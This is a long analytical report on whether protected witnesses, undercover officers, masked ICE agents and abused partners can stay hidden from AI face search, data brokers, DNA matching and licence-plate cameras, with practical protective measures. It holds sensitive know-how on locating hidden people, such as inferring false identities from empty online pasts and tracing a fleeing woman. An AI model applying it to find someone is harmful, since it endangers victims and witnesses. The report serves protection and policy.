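Phones often store the time and coordinates in the picture file, so someone who receives the original can read the location directly. Removing this metadata is worth doing because it blocks the easiest way to locate the photo, but it has no effect on the methods above, which use only what the picture shows.

Cropping removes information for good, but only what the person thinks to crop. A picture of a child cut out against a plain background has little that could be matched to a property listing, but it still shows the child's face. If the picture is cropped to the cake instead, the face is gone but the kitchen counter is still visible. Reflections are also easy to miss. Christy Kinahan accidentally caught his own in a picture he posted, according to Bellingcat's *Cartel King Kinahan's Google Reviews Expose Travel Partners* (2024).

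Light blurring gives less protection than it appears to. The review of face recognition describes a test on tiny faces cut out of crowd scenes, averaging 20 by 16 pixels, which most people would struggle to recognize. The best software still ranked the right person first in about 76% of searches of a collection of 5,139 people. It would do worse on a gallery of billions, but a husband with a few hundred local pictures would be searching a smaller gallery than the test used. A solid block over the whole face is safer because it leaves no facial detail to compare. Testing a blur by showing the picture to friends may be misleading. *Identity masking effectiveness and gesture recognition* (2023) found that human viewers did very poorly at identifying people whose faces researchers had masked, but it did not test face search software.

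Covering part of the face when a photograph is taken makes a person somewhat harder to identify. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (Tian and Wu, 2024) found that, with mugshot-quality pictures, dark sunglasses reduce search accuracy by about as much as strong blur, and that sunglasses and blur together reduce it further. But searchers can adapt. Digitally adding sunglasses to every picture in the gallery recovered about 38% of the lost accuracy without retraining the software.

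In 2020 NIST digitally added masks to photographs and tested face recognition programs built before the pandemic. The best program's failure rate rose from 0.3% to about 5%, and many others failed 20–50% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre-pandemic lowered*. Developers then began training on masked faces, and error rates later fell by about a quarter, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*. Those figures are six years old and come from comparing one pair of pictures at a time. Searching through billions would be harder, particularly because masks also increase false matches. Lab Manager notes that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common when both pictures showed masked faces as when the stored picture showed a bare face.

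Another defense is software that slightly changes a photograph before someone posts it. The changes are too small for people to notice, but they move the picture's embedding away from those of the person's other pictures, so a search should fail to connect them. However, a published picture cannot change, while the search service can replace its network and recompute every embedding, so the changes have to fool every later network too. The Federation notes that errors in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years, so success against an older network is weak evidence of success against a current one. Developers also recovered part of the accuracy lost to masks and sunglasses soon after they knew what to correct for, which is another reason to doubt that the changes will keep working.

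The software also protects only the pictures that someone runs through it, so a search could still find the nurse in photos that the clinic and her neighbors post.

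## Can witnesses and undercover officers still live under a false identity?

A protected witness can probably still live under a false identity if she cuts herself off from her old life and the people looking for her are not a government. Undercover officers are in a worse position because they spend months with the people they are deceiving, any of whom can take their picture, and many go home to their real families during that time. No public figures show how often AI exposes either group, so the evidence is limited to a few cases, one government audit and how these identities work.

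### Building the identity

A false identity needs several parts because people test it in different ways. A bank clerk looks at documents. An employer or landlord looks for evidence to support the documents, such as a credit history or a former boss who answers the phone. A neighbor asks where the new family came from and notices if the answers change.

The U.S. Marshals Service, which protects federal witnesses, can give a witness a new Social Security number and other identity papers, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. Because these papers are genuine, they pass the checks that catch forgeries, and the office that issued them will confirm them.

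Creating the supporting records, which police call backstopping, takes more work. The FBI has had a Covert Backstopping Unit. If an undercover officer claims to run a trucking firm, someone has to register the firm, answer its phone and put up a website. The dates have to fit too, since a firm that has supposedly traded for ten years should not have a three-week-old website.

An invented past is easiest to keep up when it stays close to the truth. A man who grew up on a farm can talk about farming under any name, but he could not sustain a story about dental school for long. However, the true details that make his story easy to tell are also the lasting traits that AI systems use to match a new account to an old one.

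A witness also has to cut ties. If she phones her mother every Sunday, anyone watching the mother has a way to find her. An undercover officer can't cut ties in the same way, because the assignment will end. Until it does, the officer has to keep two lives apart.

The main danger for a witness is that a pursuer who knows their old name could find the new one. An undercover officer is more at risk from someone who knows only the new name and could work out that it is false.

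### The American and British programs

The U.S. Witness Security Program has operated since 1971. Most of its witnesses testify against organized crime groups, gangs or terrorists. The agency proposing a witness, the federal prosecutor and the U.S. Marshals all vet the candidate, and a Justice Department office decides. Witnesses and their families typically receive new identities and money for living costs and medical care. The Marshals guard them around the clock only in what they call high-threat environments, such as trials. The rest of the time, their safety depends mainly on nobody connecting their new names with their old ones.

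The U.S. Marshals Service's *Witness Security* lists about 19,250 people protected so far. The agency's earlier total of 18,400 consisted of roughly 8,500 witnesses and 9,900 relatives. So each witness brings, on average, more than one relative who must keep the same secret, and some of those relatives are children.

The Marshals claim that no participant who followed the program's rules has been injured or killed "while under the active protection of the U.S. Marshals Service". They also make a broader claim, that no such participant "has ever been harmed or killed". The narrower claim excludes anyone whose active protection has ended. Both exclude people who broke the rules, for example by visiting a dying parent, and pursuers are most likely to find those people. Neither would count a case where someone found a witness but the Marshals moved the witness in time. The claims are a good reason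 to follow the rules, but they can't show how hard protected people are to find. Most of the period they cover also came before cheap face search.

The UK Protected Persons Service covers a wider group: witnesses, people helping with investigations of serious crime and people at risk of "honour-based violence", if their local police cannot provide the protection they need, according to the National Crime Agency's *Protected persons*. When the UK government announced the service in 2013, it said the service was for people whose lives were at real and immediate risk. Regional police units did much of the work until April 1, 2019, when the National Crime Agency took them over. London's Metropolitan Police, Police Scotland and the Police Service of Northern Ireland still have their own units.

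Protecting someone in the UK usually means moving them and keeping their new location secret. The agency gives no exact number of clients, only "thousands of cases in the last 20 years or so".

Such a program also creates its own records. The National Crime Agency's *Privacy Notice* for protected people lists photographs, bank details, medical records, work history, online identifiers and genetic or biometric data among the information the agency may collect. The agency may share personal information with tax and benefits offices, housing providers, charities and contractors, which must keep it secure. A housing provider doesn't need to know why a tenant moved, but each added organization is a place where an employee could sell an address or a hacker could steal one.

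### A former commissioner's warning

Fraser Sampson, the UK's former Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, doubts that governments can keep promising people anonymity. In *Exposed*, a December 2025 article for the trade site Biometric Update, he starts from a report on a British informer codenamed Steaknife and asks how far the state will be able to offer such people anonymity.

Sampson argues that anyone can now search for matches to a face using pictures from a graduation, an amateur play or a park run. Private phones, doorbells and dashboard cameras collect far more of these pictures than the state's own cameras do. Rules that restrict the host country's use of face search do not bind a hostile government. He adds that hiding has become harder because banks and other services demand biometric proof of identity, and friends and relatives take someone's silence online as a sign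 that they should look for her. He concludes that all this is "a fatal threat to the traditional tradecraft of asset-handling".

Sampson offers one case. An Italian mafia boss escaped from a Rome prison in 2002, and about 20 years later detectives spotted him on Google Street View in Spain. He was hiding without any government's help, and in Sampson's account detectives noticed him, not face recognition software. Sampson gives no figures on protected people who have been found. His argument shows that pursuers have better tools, but not how often those tools succeed against a well-run program. Agencies could count the clients they have had to move a second time, but they have good reason not to publish the number, because pursuers could use it to judge how well their own methods work.

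### Where the old life shows through

Old photographs stay online after a witness changes her name, and face search can match them to new ones, as it did for the fugitive Daniela Klette. A protection program can tell a witness to stay off social media, but it can't stop her new colleagues from posting photos of her.

A witness's relatives and old acquaintances can also expose her. The Marshals can move her children, but her cousins, old neighbors and classmates stay where they are and keep posting online. Most of their posts are about the past, which a pursuer already knows. It would be more dangerous if a relative who is secretly in touch with her mentioned a visit, or if her teenage child opened an account and looked up an old best friend.

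Consumer DNA tests can reveal family ties even if no one in the family posts anything online. A testing company compares each customer's DNA with every other customer's, lists those who share long stretches, and estimates how they are related. Third cousins share less than 1% of their DNA, but that is usually enough for a match. In 2018 the geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that a database of about 1.3 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative for roughly 60% of people of European descent. Detectives use these matches to identify suspects from crime-scene DNA.

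Suppose a protected witness's adult daughter takes a DNA test out of curiosity about her ancestry. Her father's nephew took one years ago, and he is now matched with a first cousin whose surname he has never heard. If her father testified against his own relatives, as some members of crime families do, the nephew may tell the people who want her father dead. The match doesn't require AI, but an AI agent could help the nephew find out where she lives.

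Licence offices look for people with two identities. Most offices in the United States and Canada use face recognition to prevent fraud, according to *Facial recognition* by AAMVA, the association that represents them. The software compares an applicant's picture with those on file, and trained staff examine the likely matches. AAMVA's policy is to support "one person, one record", which a protected witness violates. Route Fifty's *States crack down on driver's license fraud* (2015) describes a man who had escaped from a North Carolina prison in the 1970s. Iowa officials identified him when he applied for a licence under another name. A witness who applies in a state that still has her old picture could be flagged in the same way unless someone has prepared the system for her.

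Sampson's point about banks needs a qualification. A bank that asks a customer for a selfie typically compares it with the photo on her identity document. A witness passes that check because the document is genuine and shows her own face. She risks exposure when an organization searches for her face in a large collection of photos, because the collection may include an old photo of her under her old name.

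Governments hold the largest collections of that kind. U.S. immigration agents use a phone app that draws on federal databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). In official tests on mugshots, the best software made about two false matches per billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of the federal databases would return two or three strangers. A witness's old record would then be on a very short list, although a picture taken in the street would give much worse results.

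A government can prepare its own databases for a new identity, but not those of other countries. Suppose a witness gave her fingerprints at a foreign border in 2019 and returns in 2027 with a new passport. That country then has both her names. She could avoid this by never going back, but an undercover officer posing as an international smuggler may have to travel.

### What an empty past gives away

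Someone with a new identity has no online history under the new name unless a program has created one. How suspicious that looks depends on who is checking. Suppose five kinds of trace, such as an old race result or a wedding page, each exist for 60% of real people of a certain age. If the traces are independent, only about 1% of those people have none (0.4⁵). Nearly all new false identities have none, so an empty past is about 100 times as common among them as among real ones.

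An empty past is weak evidence that a stranger is living under a false identity. If 1% of the 260 million American adults have one, that is 2.6 million people, while the Marshals have protected about 19,250 people since 1971. But suppose a gang is sure that exactly one of its 40 associates is an undercover officer. The odds against any one of them being the officer start at 39 to 1. If the officer is certain to have an empty past and each of the others has a 1% chance of having one, the odds that an associate with an empty past is the officer are 100 to 39, or about 72%.

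These figures exaggerate the risk somewhat, because people who lack one kind of trace tend to lack the others too. Many older people, recent immigrants and women who have fled their husbands have very little online history, and the gang could easily kill one of them by mistake. Planting a false history would reduce the suspicion, but only if it were done well. When a volunteer in Paleka and colleagues' dossier study planted false details, the AI agent noticed.

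### The cartel and the city's cameras

The best-documented exposure of people secretly helping the police started with an official who was not hiding. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes the case. The audit examines how the FBI deals with "ubiquitous technical surveillance", its term for the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or locations. The data comes from cameras, phones, payments, travel records and online activity.

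In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case of the drug lord El Chapo, someone connected to his cartel told an agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people going in and out of the U.S. embassy in Mexico City and picked out several of interest, including an FBI assistant legal attaché. He used the attaché's phone number to obtain call records and the phone's location. He also used the city's camera system to follow the attaché and identify the people the attaché met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used this information to intimidate, and sometimes kill, potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

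It is not entirely clear how the hacker got the phone data. The auditors say in one passage that he used the phone number and in another that he compromised the phone. Reuters replaced "hacked phones" with "used phone data" in the headline of its article *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025).

The hacker did not need AI, because the phone's location would have shown him which cameras to check, rather than searching the whole city. Meeting the official was enough to expose the sources, even if they made no mistakes online.

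AI would let someone do the same with less information. A city with 10,000 cameras would record 240,000 hours of video a day, and 30,000 people would have to work eight-hour shifts to watch it all. Face recognition software could search all of it for one official, without phone data, and repeat the search for everyone who leaves the embassy. It could also list the people who appear near an official more than once, and face search might then supply some of their names.

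Poor pictures would limit this, as the surveillance-video test in the previous section showed. But sources usually meet their contacts more than once. If the software had an independent 50% chance of recognizing a source at each meeting, it would have about a 94% chance of recognizing them at least once in four meetings (1 − 0.5⁴).

The inspector general had already warned the FBI's director in a December 2022 memorandum that advances in data mining, facial recognition and hacking had made it easier than ever for hostile states, terrorists and criminal networks to identify FBI personnel and operations. Some pursuers use much simpler methods. The leader of one organized crime family, who suspected an employee of informing, went through the employee's call logs for numbers that might belong to law enforcement and searched for one of them online.

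### How the FBI responded

After the 2022 memorandum, the FBI's director put this kind of surveillance in the agency's top risk category and set up a group of senior executives, called the Red Team, to find weaknesses and plan repairs. When the auditors asked for the group's analysis of weaknesses, they received only a single page of general headings. The page did not include most of the weaknesses that the FBI's Counterintelligence Division had already identified in a detailed study of how surveillance could affect a typical case. The FBI later explained that the page was just an outline.

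The auditors reviewed the FBI's draft repair plan in September 2023, and the FBI had still not finished it when they wrote their report. They found that most of the plan's actions were short-term. A tradecraft unit with expertise in the problem had no authority to make other parts of the FBI follow its advice. All employees had to take a 45-minute course every two years, but the advanced courses were optional and had few places.

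The inspector general made four recommendations, one of which was to establish a clear line of authority for responding to incidents. The FBI neither agreed nor disagreed with them but promised corrective action. The audit mostly covers the period from 2018 to January 2024, before AI agents could write dossiers at the prices Paleka and colleagues measured. It is good evidence that a large agency was slow to adapt to a known threat, but poor evidence of how well the FBI is prepared now.

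### Unmasking immigration agents

AI has helped to name officers in the United States, although the known examples are masked agents, not people living under false names. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people it believes are in the country unlawfully, and many of its agents wear masks. Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, runs ICE List, a website that names ICE employees.

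Skinner told Ng for the 2025 Politico article *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* that he and his volunteers had identified at least 20 masked officers. An AI tool generates an estimate of the whole face from a still of an arrest video if at least 35% of the face is visible. Volunteers then run the generated face through face search, which often leads to a social media profile.

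Skinner said that about 60% of the results were wrong. At that rate, finding 20 officers would also have produced about 30 wrong matches. Volunteers check each result another way before publishing a name, but Skinner is the only source for how well that works, and ICE did not comment on the accuracy of the names. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a U.S. civil liberties group, told Ng that searching with an artificial image is an unreliable use of face recognition. The tool can fill in a plausible nose and mouth but can't determine what the real ones look like.

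Leaks have exposed far more officers than AI has. In early 2026 Skinner said that a whistleblower in the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, had given him details of about 4,500 people. About 2,000 were frontline officers and 2,500 worked in support roles, according to Police1's *‘ICE List’ doxxing site alleges DHS whistleblower leaked identities of 4,500 agents*. Skinner had reported identifying 20 people with AI.

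A much larger leak followed in October. Hackers calling themselves the Department of Peace took records through the Department of Homeland Security's employee login service, and their allies published a searchable database of more than 41,000 employees and contractors. The database included undercover investigators, according to The Washington Post's *Hackers identify thousands of DHS employees in massive data breach* (2026). NPR's *Hackers expose the identities of more than 40,000 DHS employees* (2026) put the total at about a fifth of the department's workforce. Post reporters used the leaked contact details to reach several officers, who had not yet heard about the breach.

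Leaks and AI make each other more dangerous. An AI agent can start from a leaked name and build a dossier that includes relatives and perhaps a home address. A leaked staff list also helps a gang that already suspects someone, because it narrows the search from everyone online to the people on the list. So even an undercover officer whose online past reveals nothing can depend on the security of an employer's personnel files.

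### ICE's contract with ZeroFox

ICE has also turned to AI to protect its staff. At the end of August 2026, its acting director emailed all employees about a "Doxing Mitigation Initiative" using the company ZeroFox, according to *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) in The Intercept. The Department of Homeland Security had signed a $15 million contract with ZeroFox in July. The company sells AI software meant to stop data leaks on social media and the dark web (sites that only special software can reach).

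Neither ICE nor the company told Loftus how the initiative would work. One ICE official thought it sounded like "inside surveillance" and feared that it might expose whistleblowers and critics of the administration. The concern has some basis, since software that finds leaked names could also produce clues about who leaked them, and ZeroFox has identified and categorized political activists. But the official was guessing, and Loftus found no evidence that ICE had used the software in this way. The hackers in October got in through the department's own login service, so monitoring other websites would probably not have stopped them.

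### Who should know an officer's name?

Supporters of anonymity cite threats to officers. An ICE spokesperson told Ng that masks "are for safety, not secrecy" and that officers and their families were increasingly the targets of assaults. John Sandweg, a former acting director of ICE, called the October leak a "nightmare scenario" that could also endanger investigations of gangs and drug cartels. Undercover officers have the strongest claim to anonymity, because an officer inside a gang cannot do the job under her own name and may be killed if the gang learns it.

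People who publish officers' names argue that officers use their power in public and should be publicly accountable for it. Ryan Ottignon, a journalist who helped build the October database, told NPR that officials were going into communities in masks and plain clothes and that oversight was necessary. Skinner says publishing names does not endanger officers, because ICE List leaves out addresses and contact details. This is a weak defense, since Skinner also concedes that a name is enough to find an officer's personal data.

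Secrecy can also hide abuses in undercover work. Associated Press' *Documents show federal surveillance operation in Minnesota targeted progressive groups, unions* (2026) describes court documents about a broad undercover operation against groups protesting an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. According to documents described in Sledge's *Secret ICE Agent Tried to “Entice” Minneapolis Activists Into Confrontational Tactics* (2026), an undercover ICE agent offered to build tools for "direct-action" protests. Without the documents, the activists might never have known that the offer came from an agent.

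Britain has been examining the same problem since 2015, when the government set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry after activists and journalists revealed that police officers had spied on political groups for years. Some officers had taken the names of dead children, and some had long relationships with women who did not know their real identities. One woman whose partner had vanished searched the registers of births and deaths by hand and found that his name belonged to a boy who had died in childhood. She did this from public records, long before AI tools could help, and it took her years.

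In a 2023 interim report on the years up to 1982, the inquiry's chairman concluded that the main unit's aims had not justified its methods. The inquiry has questioned officers without naming all of them. It has published many officers' cover names, so that people they deceived can come forward, but has withheld some of their real names. An arresting officer could similarly wear a number, with a court or complaints body holding the name. That would meet much of the demand for accountability without giving the public a name to search, but it would work only if people trust the body that holds the list and no one can identify the officer's face.

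U.S. lawmakers proposed opposite remedies in 2025. One bill would require ICE officers to identify themselves clearly, and another would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with the intent to obstruct a criminal investigation. Laperruque preferred to avoid this conflict by letting people remove their personal data from the internet. Someone who knew an officer's name could then find much less personal information, but the public could still learn who had made an arrest.

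### Changing how the programs work

One adaptation, which makes sense mainly for agencies that create false identities, is to shorten undercover deployments. If a group has a 2% chance each month of discovering an officer, the chance over five years is about 70% (1 − 0.98⁶⁰), compared with about 11% over six months. But ten officers who each serve six months are exposed for 60 months in total, so the chance that the group unmasks at least one of them is again about 70%. It may be higher, because groups probably check newcomers most closely. Shorter deployments reduce how much each officer has to lose and how deeply the officer can deceive people, but they also leave less time to earn the trust that some investigations require.

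Agencies can also check recruits' online pasts earlier. A recruit whose police graduation pictures are already online is a poor choice for undercover work, and it is better to learn that before she spends a year in training. Agencies also have to start building the records behind a false identity early, because nobody can create a five-year-old social media account today. Starting early means the agency has to guard a list of people it may send undercover years later. Every institution that protects people already in hiding should search for traces of them.

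Government face and fingerprint databases are the hardest part to adapt. A program can't simply delete a witness's old record, because many protected witnesses are former criminals who cooperated with prosecutors, and police need to connect them with their past if they commit another crime. Instead, the program can keep the old and new records and mark them, so that an ordinary search does not show the connection and the program learns that someone has looked.

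Marking a protected person's record can reveal that they are protected. If a search on a witness's picture returns "access restricted", the clerk at the licence office learns that the woman at the counter has some special status. A corrupt employee checking people for a gang would only have to look for results that differ from the rest. It is safer for the system to return the same kind of answer it would give for anyone with one record and no history, and to keep the link between her real and false names in a separate system that very few people can open.

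That system would also need its own login. The October hackers entered through a login service that employees use for many internal systems, and they could have reached a list of protected people kept behind it. No design solves the problem abroad, because a foreign government could hide the match between a witness's two names only if her own government first told it both.

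## Can abused partners still keep their address secret?

An abused woman who moves away can usually keep her new address out of shelter files and most government records. She has much less control over companies that sell personal data, relatives who post photographs, and roadside cameras that read license plates. If she has children with the man she left, he may also learn roughly where she lives from a court case.

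### What a former partner already has

Unlike a gang looking for a witness, a former partner knows where the woman's parents live, who her oldest friends are, what illnesses she has and how she writes. He may have set up her phone and still know the passwords. He also has only one person to find. SPARC, a US resource center on stalking, reports that 80% of stalking victims say the stalker used technology. Most people stalked with technology know their stalker, who is more often an acquaintance than a partner.

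An abuser who has children with his victim has legal rights that no other searcher has. In nearly every US state, the courts of the state where the child has lived for the past six months have priority in custody cases. If the mother files there, he learns from the filing which state she is in. She must normally tell the court where the child has lived over the past five years, although a judge can seal that information if disclosing it would endanger her or the child. In England and Wales, a parent can give her contact details on a separate form that the court keeps from the other side.

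An address is hard to keep secret if the court grants the abusive parent visits. A seven-year-old who spends Saturday with her father can tell him the name of her school, and nobody should expect her to lie. *Post-separation abuse*, a peer-reviewed analysis, describes the legal system for divorce and custody as the main influence on whether abused parents can stay safe. It also criticizes the research that guides family judges for treating conflict as mutual, which hides one parent's abuse of the other.

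### The danger after leaving

About 1,700 American women a year are killed by a partner, according to the same analysis. Extrapolating from a study of 12 cities, it estimates that 44% of them had separated from him before the killing. Far fewer than 44% of women have recently separated, so the risk is concentrated in that group. If they made up 10% of all women with a current or recent partner, an invented figure, their risk would be about seven times that of the others (0.44/0.10 divided by 0.56/0.90).

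Surveys mostly find that non-fatal partner violence is also more common among separating and divorced women than among married women. *Partner violence surrounding divorce* cites a study of clinics and food programs in Minnesota, where separating women were 6.5 times as likely as married women to have suffered partner violence in the past year, and divorced women 2.5 times as likely. It also cites a comparison of 19 countries that questioned this pattern. Violence drives some women to leave, so leaving does not cause all of the difference.

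Mothers face more danger than other women when they separate. Molina, Wagner and Kreyenfeld (2025), in *Women's economic independence and physical intimate partner violence (IPV) during separation*, analyzed 786 yearly observations of German women who had separated since their last interview. Mothers of minor children had about twice the odds of physical violence as other women. If 5% of the other women had suffered it, about 9% of the mothers would have.

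None of these studies counted how many of the women were in hiding. Many attackers already knew where to find the woman because she had stayed in the family home or moved in with her parents. The figures therefore show when secrecy matters most, but not how often it saves someone.

### What a shelter must keep confidential

The Violence Against Women Act bars US shelters that receive federal money from disclosing identifying information about anyone who has asked for help, unless she gives informed written consent with a time limit. A shelter cannot refuse to help her because she won't sign, and an abusive father cannot sign on behalf of his child. If a court orders disclosure, the shelter must try to notify the woman and take steps to protect her. The Family Violence Prevention and Services Act also bars anyone from publishing the address of a funded shelter that keeps its location confidential,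 unless the people who run the shelter give written permission.

Shelter staff should give a husband who phones the same answer whether or not his wife is there. If they tell some callers "she isn't here" and others "we can't comment," they will reveal who is staying there. But confidentiality rules don't bind the taxi driver who drops her off or another resident's sister, and they can't stop a child's tablet from sending its location to the father's account.

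A shelter stay is also usually short. When it ends, the woman needs a lease, a school place for her child and a driver's license, all of which create new records.

### How address confidentiality programs work

An address confidentiality program gives an abused partner a substitute address to use in records instead of her home address. Some states call it Safe at Home. The aim is to make an assailant less likely to find her home, according to *Voting and State Address Confidentiality Programs* (2026), a briefing from the US National Association of Secretaries of State.

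An abused partner often applies to the program through a trained advocate. The state gives her a mailing address at a government office and a card with a participant number. When she applies for a license or registers to vote, she shows the card, and the agency records the substitute address. The program's office forwards her mail to her home and releases her real address only in limited circumstances, such as under a court order.

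About 40 states have an address confidentiality program, according to the Safety Net Project, the technology arm of the National Network to End Domestic Violence. The Missouri Secretary of State's *Address Confidentiality Programs by State* lists none in Alabama or Alaska, and one in Arkansas that covers only driver's licenses. Some states offer only a confidential voter listing, which protects only election records, according to Nonprofit VOTE's *Voting and Domestic Violence*.

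Eligibility also differs by state. The National Network to End Domestic Violence's *State Address Confidentiality Laws* (2022) lists California as accepting victims of domestic violence, stalking or sexual assault, as well as reproductive health workers and patients. Colorado required evidence of the abuse and a move within the past 90 days or plans to move, so a woman who heard about the program four months after moving could have been too late.

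Michigan's program covers dealings with government agencies, including public schools. A survivor there told Gander Newsroom that authorities had warned her several times that her imprisoned ex-husband was trying to hire someone to kill her. Prison kept him from searching for her himself, but he could still ask others to search.

Address confidentiality programs cannot recall records that agencies have already published, and private companies often don't have to accept the substitute address. If a participant buys a house in her own name, many states still publish the deed. The substitute address also reveals her state. If that state is California, with about 39 million people, it narrows a search of the US population by a factor of almost nine, or about 3 bits.

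### When a company sells the address

A survivor who does everything right with government agencies still has to give her real address to an electricity company or an online shop. If that information reaches a data broker, the broker can link it to her old records through an email address she kept. The law article *Brokering Safety* warns that a victim may move, change her number and enroll in an address program, but that a broker can defeat all these steps by selling her updated information.

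The article describes a woman it calls Ella, whose former boyfriend almost killed her. She left the internet, moved to another city, and changed her name, phone number and career, yet he found her again each time she tried to rebuild her life. She spent hundreds of hours looking for her own data, which she described as "like playing whack-a-mole". He probably found her through data brokers, since several people-search sites listed her, but she did not know how he had found her parents' details.

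Dodds's *How mainstream online tools are exposing Americans to organized crime* describes a financial consultant whose stalker pursued her for 13 years. She believes he used data brokers to follow her through several moves. Another woman, called Julia, had better evidence, because her stalker told her, "I found your info online." For a small fee, Julia then bought a report on herself that listed her past addresses, roommates and closest friends. Her stalker was her partner's ex-girlfriend, who had no shared history with Julia that could have helped her find Julia.

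Belle Torek of the National Network to End Domestic Violence told Dodds that broker data appears as a tool of abuse "with alarming frequency", but gave no number. Even the best-known cases can be less certain than they sound. *Brokered Violence* (Adler, Kadri and Sharma, 2025) says that the man accused of killing a Minnesota politician bought dossiers for less than the price of a tank of gas. Dodds reports that the FBI's affidavit described a notebook listing 11 broker sites but did not say whether he had used them.

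Survivors can ask brokers to delete their records, and some states have laws that make this easier. But removing a listing leaves the original court or property record in place, and new data can bring the listing back within months. The US has at least 750 brokers. At ten minutes per request, one round would take 125 hours.

### Police officers and license-plate cameras

Some abusers have access to much better tools than a people-search site. Flock Safety, an American company, sells roadside cameras that use AI to read the license plates of passing cars. A police officer can enter a plate number and see where and when the cameras recorded that car, often across state lines and without a warrant. He can also get an alert whenever a camera records it, or search by a car's appearance if he doesn't know the plate.

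Flock told The Washington Post for *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) that its more than 120,000 cameras record 20 billion plates a month. With roughly 285 million registered vehicles in the US, that averages about 70 sightings per vehicle per month, and far more for those driven daily in towns with many cameras.

The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing license plate readers. In 26 cases, investigators said the targets were current or former partners, those partners' new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet. A police chief near Atlanta looked up his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. He always seemed to know where his ex-girlfriend was, so she searched her home for hidden cameras and had a mechanic check her car for trackers.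 When he admitted using Flock's plate readers, she asked for a restraining order, but a judge refused because she could not prove that the abuse was continuing.

The cameras also exposed the day care center that a Kansas woman had hidden from her ex-husband, a police lieutenant, out of fear. He described their children's center to her, and later pleaded guilty to stalking and computer crime.

A Massachusetts case comes closest to the situation of someone in hiding. A woman told Boston 25 News that she had left an abusive relationship with a police officer about five years earlier, then moved and changed her identity and phone number. This summer she discovered that he had searched for her through Flock. According to Jalopnik's *Woman Changed Her Identity To Escape Abusive Cop Ex-Boyfriend* (2026), he had also run her through the state's criminal records system at least five times and looked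 up her vehicle in another police database. According to the headline, he found her, but the reported findings cover only his searches and do not show that he came to her door. The case still shows a weakness in changing plates, because a stalker with access to vehicle records can look up the new number. An address program hides where the car's owner lives, but it does not hide the car from Flock's cameras.

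An abuser who is not a police officer can pose the same threat if he knows one. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, a case list by the Institute for Justice, a US civil liberties law firm, includes an officer in San Jose, California, whose department fired him for allegedly tracking a domestic-violence victim on behalf of her abuser. The officer was not criminally charged. A separate Institute for Justice (2026) summary describes a Texas deputy who searched 83,000 cameras for a woman at her abusive partner's request.

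Court orders did not always stop the searches. Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026) reported an officer's arrest over more than 2,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend. The Institute for Justice lists what appears to be the same case and says the woman already had an order of protection.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argued that the search logs help investigators catch abusers, and that the misuse is an acceptable trade-off for more than a million criminal investigations a year. According to Atlanta Black Star (2026), he apologized in August for police misuse of the company's data. Flock also points out that offenders are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Fifty officers would be one in 2,800 of them. But the Institute for Justice found that police discovered only a few of its dozens of cases through internal checks, and most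 emerged because a victim complained. If authorities caught only one offender in 20, the true share would be about one in 140.

Since April, Flock has offered departments optional software that scans officers' searches for suspicious patterns. *Flock is just the latest example of using surveillance to stalk women* (Mithani, 2026) points out that the software detects abuse only after it happens. Some privacy advocates want Flock to require a case number for every search, which would stop casual lookups but not an officer who enters a false number. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Mithani that the technology is "not salvageable". Cities have canceled at least 39 Flock contracts this year, but two Colorado agencies moved to another plate-reader company. Survivors also depend on some surveillance products, such as doorbell cameras that show who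 is outside.

### Five traces of one woman

If the nurse from the earlier examples flees with her daughter, spends six weeks in a shelter and then rents a flat in another town, she leaves five traces.

| Trace | What it could tell her husband | Who can close it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shelter stay | The town she went to first | The shelter, by never confirming who is there | Other residents, drivers, devices she brought |
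| Driver's license and voter record | Her street address | The address program | Her state, which the substitute address shows |
| Daughter's school file | The name of the new school | The school, if a court order limits his access | His right to see the file if no order does |
| Shared phone account | Calls, and perhaps her location | The nurse, by leaving the account and resetting the child's tablet | Copies he has already saved |
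| The grandmother's photo of the girl with a swimming medal | That she still swims, and where she competes | Only the grandmother, if she agrees to remove it | Copies, and other relatives' posts |

Sole custody does not by itself give a mother control of her child's school file. Federal law gives both parents the right to inspect a child's education records, unless a court order, state law or other binding document specifically takes it away. A protection order that only tells the husband to stay away from his wife may not do that. He can also learn where the child now goes to school from the old school, because it sent the records there. The nurse therefore needs an order that takes away his right to see education records, and both schools need a copy.

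The phone is easier to deal with, since a 2022 federal law lets abuse survivors in the United States leave a shared mobile plan without the abuser's permission. But he will know from the change that she has left or discovered the tracking, so she may want to move first.

Even if the shelter, the program, the school and the nurse all close their traces completely, the grandmother's photograph will still be online.

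### What AI adds to the search

The husband would have to connect that photograph with the swim club's results and the clinic's staff page to find the flat. If the medal could have come from any of 300 clubs, spending five minutes on each club's results would take him 25 hours, and he might give up or miss the shortened name on the staff page. An AI agent could read the same pages for a few dollars and notice that the girl's age and the mother's job fit one town. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, a reply to *Brokering Safety*, criticizes privacy law for focusing on separate pieces of information. Deleting one listing doesn't help if he can still find the flat from the rest.

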